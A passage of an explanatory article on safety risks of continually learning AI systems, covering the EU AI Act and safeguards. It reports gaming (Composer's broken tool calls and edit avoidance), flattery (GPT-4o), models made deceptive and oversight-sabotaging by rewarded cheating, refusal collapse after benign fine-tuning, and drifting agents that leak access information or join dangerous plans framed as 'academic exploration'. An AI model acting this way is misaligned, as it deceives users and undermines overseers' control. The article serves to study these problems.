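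At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about live feedback because, they argue, people who need working code will notice cheating that a benchmark would miss, so each attempt serves as a bug report. They stopped Composer's deliberately broken tool calls by counting them as failures, and changed the reward again when Composer began avoiding risky edits and its editing rate fell. But in both cases engineers noticed and fixed the problem, which is the kind of human involvement Oak Lab wants to remove. Programmers can also check code more easily than someone seeking personal advice can recognize flattery.

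### Testing something that keeps changing

Freezing a model gives people a fixed version to test, compare with the last one and withdraw if necessary, though it doesn't ensure that the model has good goals. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

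OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. None checked specifically for flattery, the automated test results generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Having a fixed version helped OpenAI undo the mistake but didn't prevent it.

A streaming learner that updates five times a second goes through 432,000 versions a day, too many for anyone to run a full set of tests on each one. Cursor compromises by testing one new version every few hours.

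European law already allows for systems that learn after release. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to put them through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include software that assigns work to people based on their behaviour, which could cover a delivery firm's agent. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The original assessment must also have covered those changes, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*.

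The delivery firm could probably meet this condition for a network that only adjusts its time estimates. It could state which numbers will change, how far, and how accurate the estimates must remain. An OaK agent would be harder to describe in advance, because nobody knows which concepts and subproblems it will invent. The firm might instead promise limits on the agent's behaviour, but that may not be enough, because the article covers changes to the system as well as to its performance.

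The Act also exempts research and development before a system goes on the market, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A cutoff at market release is awkward for an agent whose development continues for as long as people use it.

### A hundred harmless examples

Regulators have reason to care about small changes. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took models that refused almost every harmful request and trained them on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. Afterwards, some models gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of the requests. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by about 10%, so a company that tested only for knowledge could miss most of the damage.

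Guo and colleagues found that the models could still recognize harmful requests. Suppose a model about to answer one has an internal score of 6 for refusing and 4 for complying, so it refuses. The harmless examples all reward complying. If they raise the score for complying to 7, the model complies even though its score for refusing is still 6. The researchers traced the change mainly to the last layers of the network. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase could halve the number of unsafe answers without changing the weights.

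Training a model on bad data in one narrow area can change its behavior in others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning also produced the effect. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice examples were bad, but with code it took three quarters.

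To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers think the model learned to imitate such characters during pretraining. Strengthening the feature makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens it, and the model also picks up the characters' other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned.

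A company is unlikely to deliberately train its model on bad advice, but it can reward cheating by accident, as Cursor did. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a model for cheating on real programming tasks made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious.

It is unclear how easily a company could repair such a model. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to reduce the misaligned answers to 0.1%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it from the next round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the protection disappeared, and so did most of the apparent rapid recovery.

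The damage is also hard to measure. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models, each trained separately on 13 datasets, for eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with almost the same overall score could behave very differently. A continual learner could therefore become less deceptive but more willing to give dangerous instructions while its overall score stayed the same.

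In their experiments, training on good answers to the same questions caused almost no misalignment, which seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' result. But the two studies used different harmless data. Good answers to risky questions may reinforce careful behaviour, while ordinary instructions mostly teach a model to comply.

### Agents that drift by themselves

In those experiments, people chose the training data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves, including a language model that invents programming problems and learns by solving them. They ran this method for 200 training steps on models with 7 billion weights and tested the models' safety every ten steps. The share of safe answers gradually fell, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a similar experiment, later safety training raised the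 share only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

Freezing the weights did not prevent this kind of drift. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent with fixed weights write itself lessons from past tasks. They also let a program rearrange the steps another agent followed and keep the arrangement that worked best. That agent ended up making three attempts at each task and combining them, which tended to favour the most detailed answer, even when it was the most harmful. The table shows how the agents responded to requests for harmful code. The fixes were short instructions, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules.

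| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Order of steps | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Order of steps | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Memory can also change an agent's behavior suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned that refunds bring good ratings. That belief was true, so testing it against experience would only have confirmed it.

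Later work reports similar problems. *SEABench* (2026) describes an agent that revealed unnecessary access information after updating its own memory and skills, while an otherwise identical agent without those updates kept it private. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes conversations between agents in which some at first refused to help with a dangerous plan, then agreed to it as "academic exploration" and added details.

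Anyone who freezes a model's weights for safety also has to monitor its memory. But an engineer can find and delete a note about refunds in that memory far more easily than a lesson spread across a billion weights.

### Which safeguards work?

Some good evidence supports monitoring. Wang and colleagues found that the feature for questionable characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their ordinary test still detected no misalignment. A company could use such a signal to stop training early. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and they compared models before and after a short period of training. They warn that longer training might require other tools, because the model's internal features could change too much.

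Limits on how far the weights can move have worked less well. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA adapters and ASAM, a training method that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Both protected the model's refusals when there was little new data, but the protection weakened as the data grew. This is a problem for a lifelong learner, which keeps receiving new data.

Sutton's learned step sizes are more selective, but they mainly protect knowledge that experience keeps testing. An agent doing ordinary work may go months without a dangerous request, and continual backprop could even reset the units that recognize one, just as it could reset the snow unit in July. A company could try adding occasional dangerous requests to the stream and rewarding the agent for refusing them. This would fit Oak Lab's rules because the agent would not need to store any of the requests. Guo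 and colleagues repaired their models with a few safety examples, which suggests that this approach might work.

Another option is to choose the training data more carefully. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that examples with large gradients degrade safety more, so a program can leave them out. This may not always help, because Guo and colleagues found that safety collapsed to a similar degree whether they picked examples by their gradients or at random. The method might also discard news that a continual learner needs, such as a shut bridge, which produces a large error and therefore a large gradient.

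*Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a way to keep a model close to earlier versions that people have approved. In simplified form, training minimizes

mismatch with current preferences + λ × distance from earlier versions.

λ sets how strongly the model is held in place, from not at all when λ is zero to almost frozen when it is very large. Someone still has to choose λ and decide which earlier versions were good.

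Saved copies let a company return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did within days. Slow drift is harder to undo. Suppose an agent's refusal rate starts at 90% and falls by 0.2 percentage points a day, and the company uses 500 new requests for each test. Any difference smaller than about 4 points could easily be due to chance, so the company might not notice the decline for almost three weeks. Going back to the last good copy would then also erase the useful learning from those weeks.

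Frozen models have their own risks, because the world changes. *Beyond Static Models* points out that regulations and social norms change, that people discover new kinds of failure after release, and that repeating the whole alignment process each time is impractical. For example, a frozen medical assistant would keep recommending a drug after doctors discovered it was dangerous, unless its maker added a warning to every user's context.
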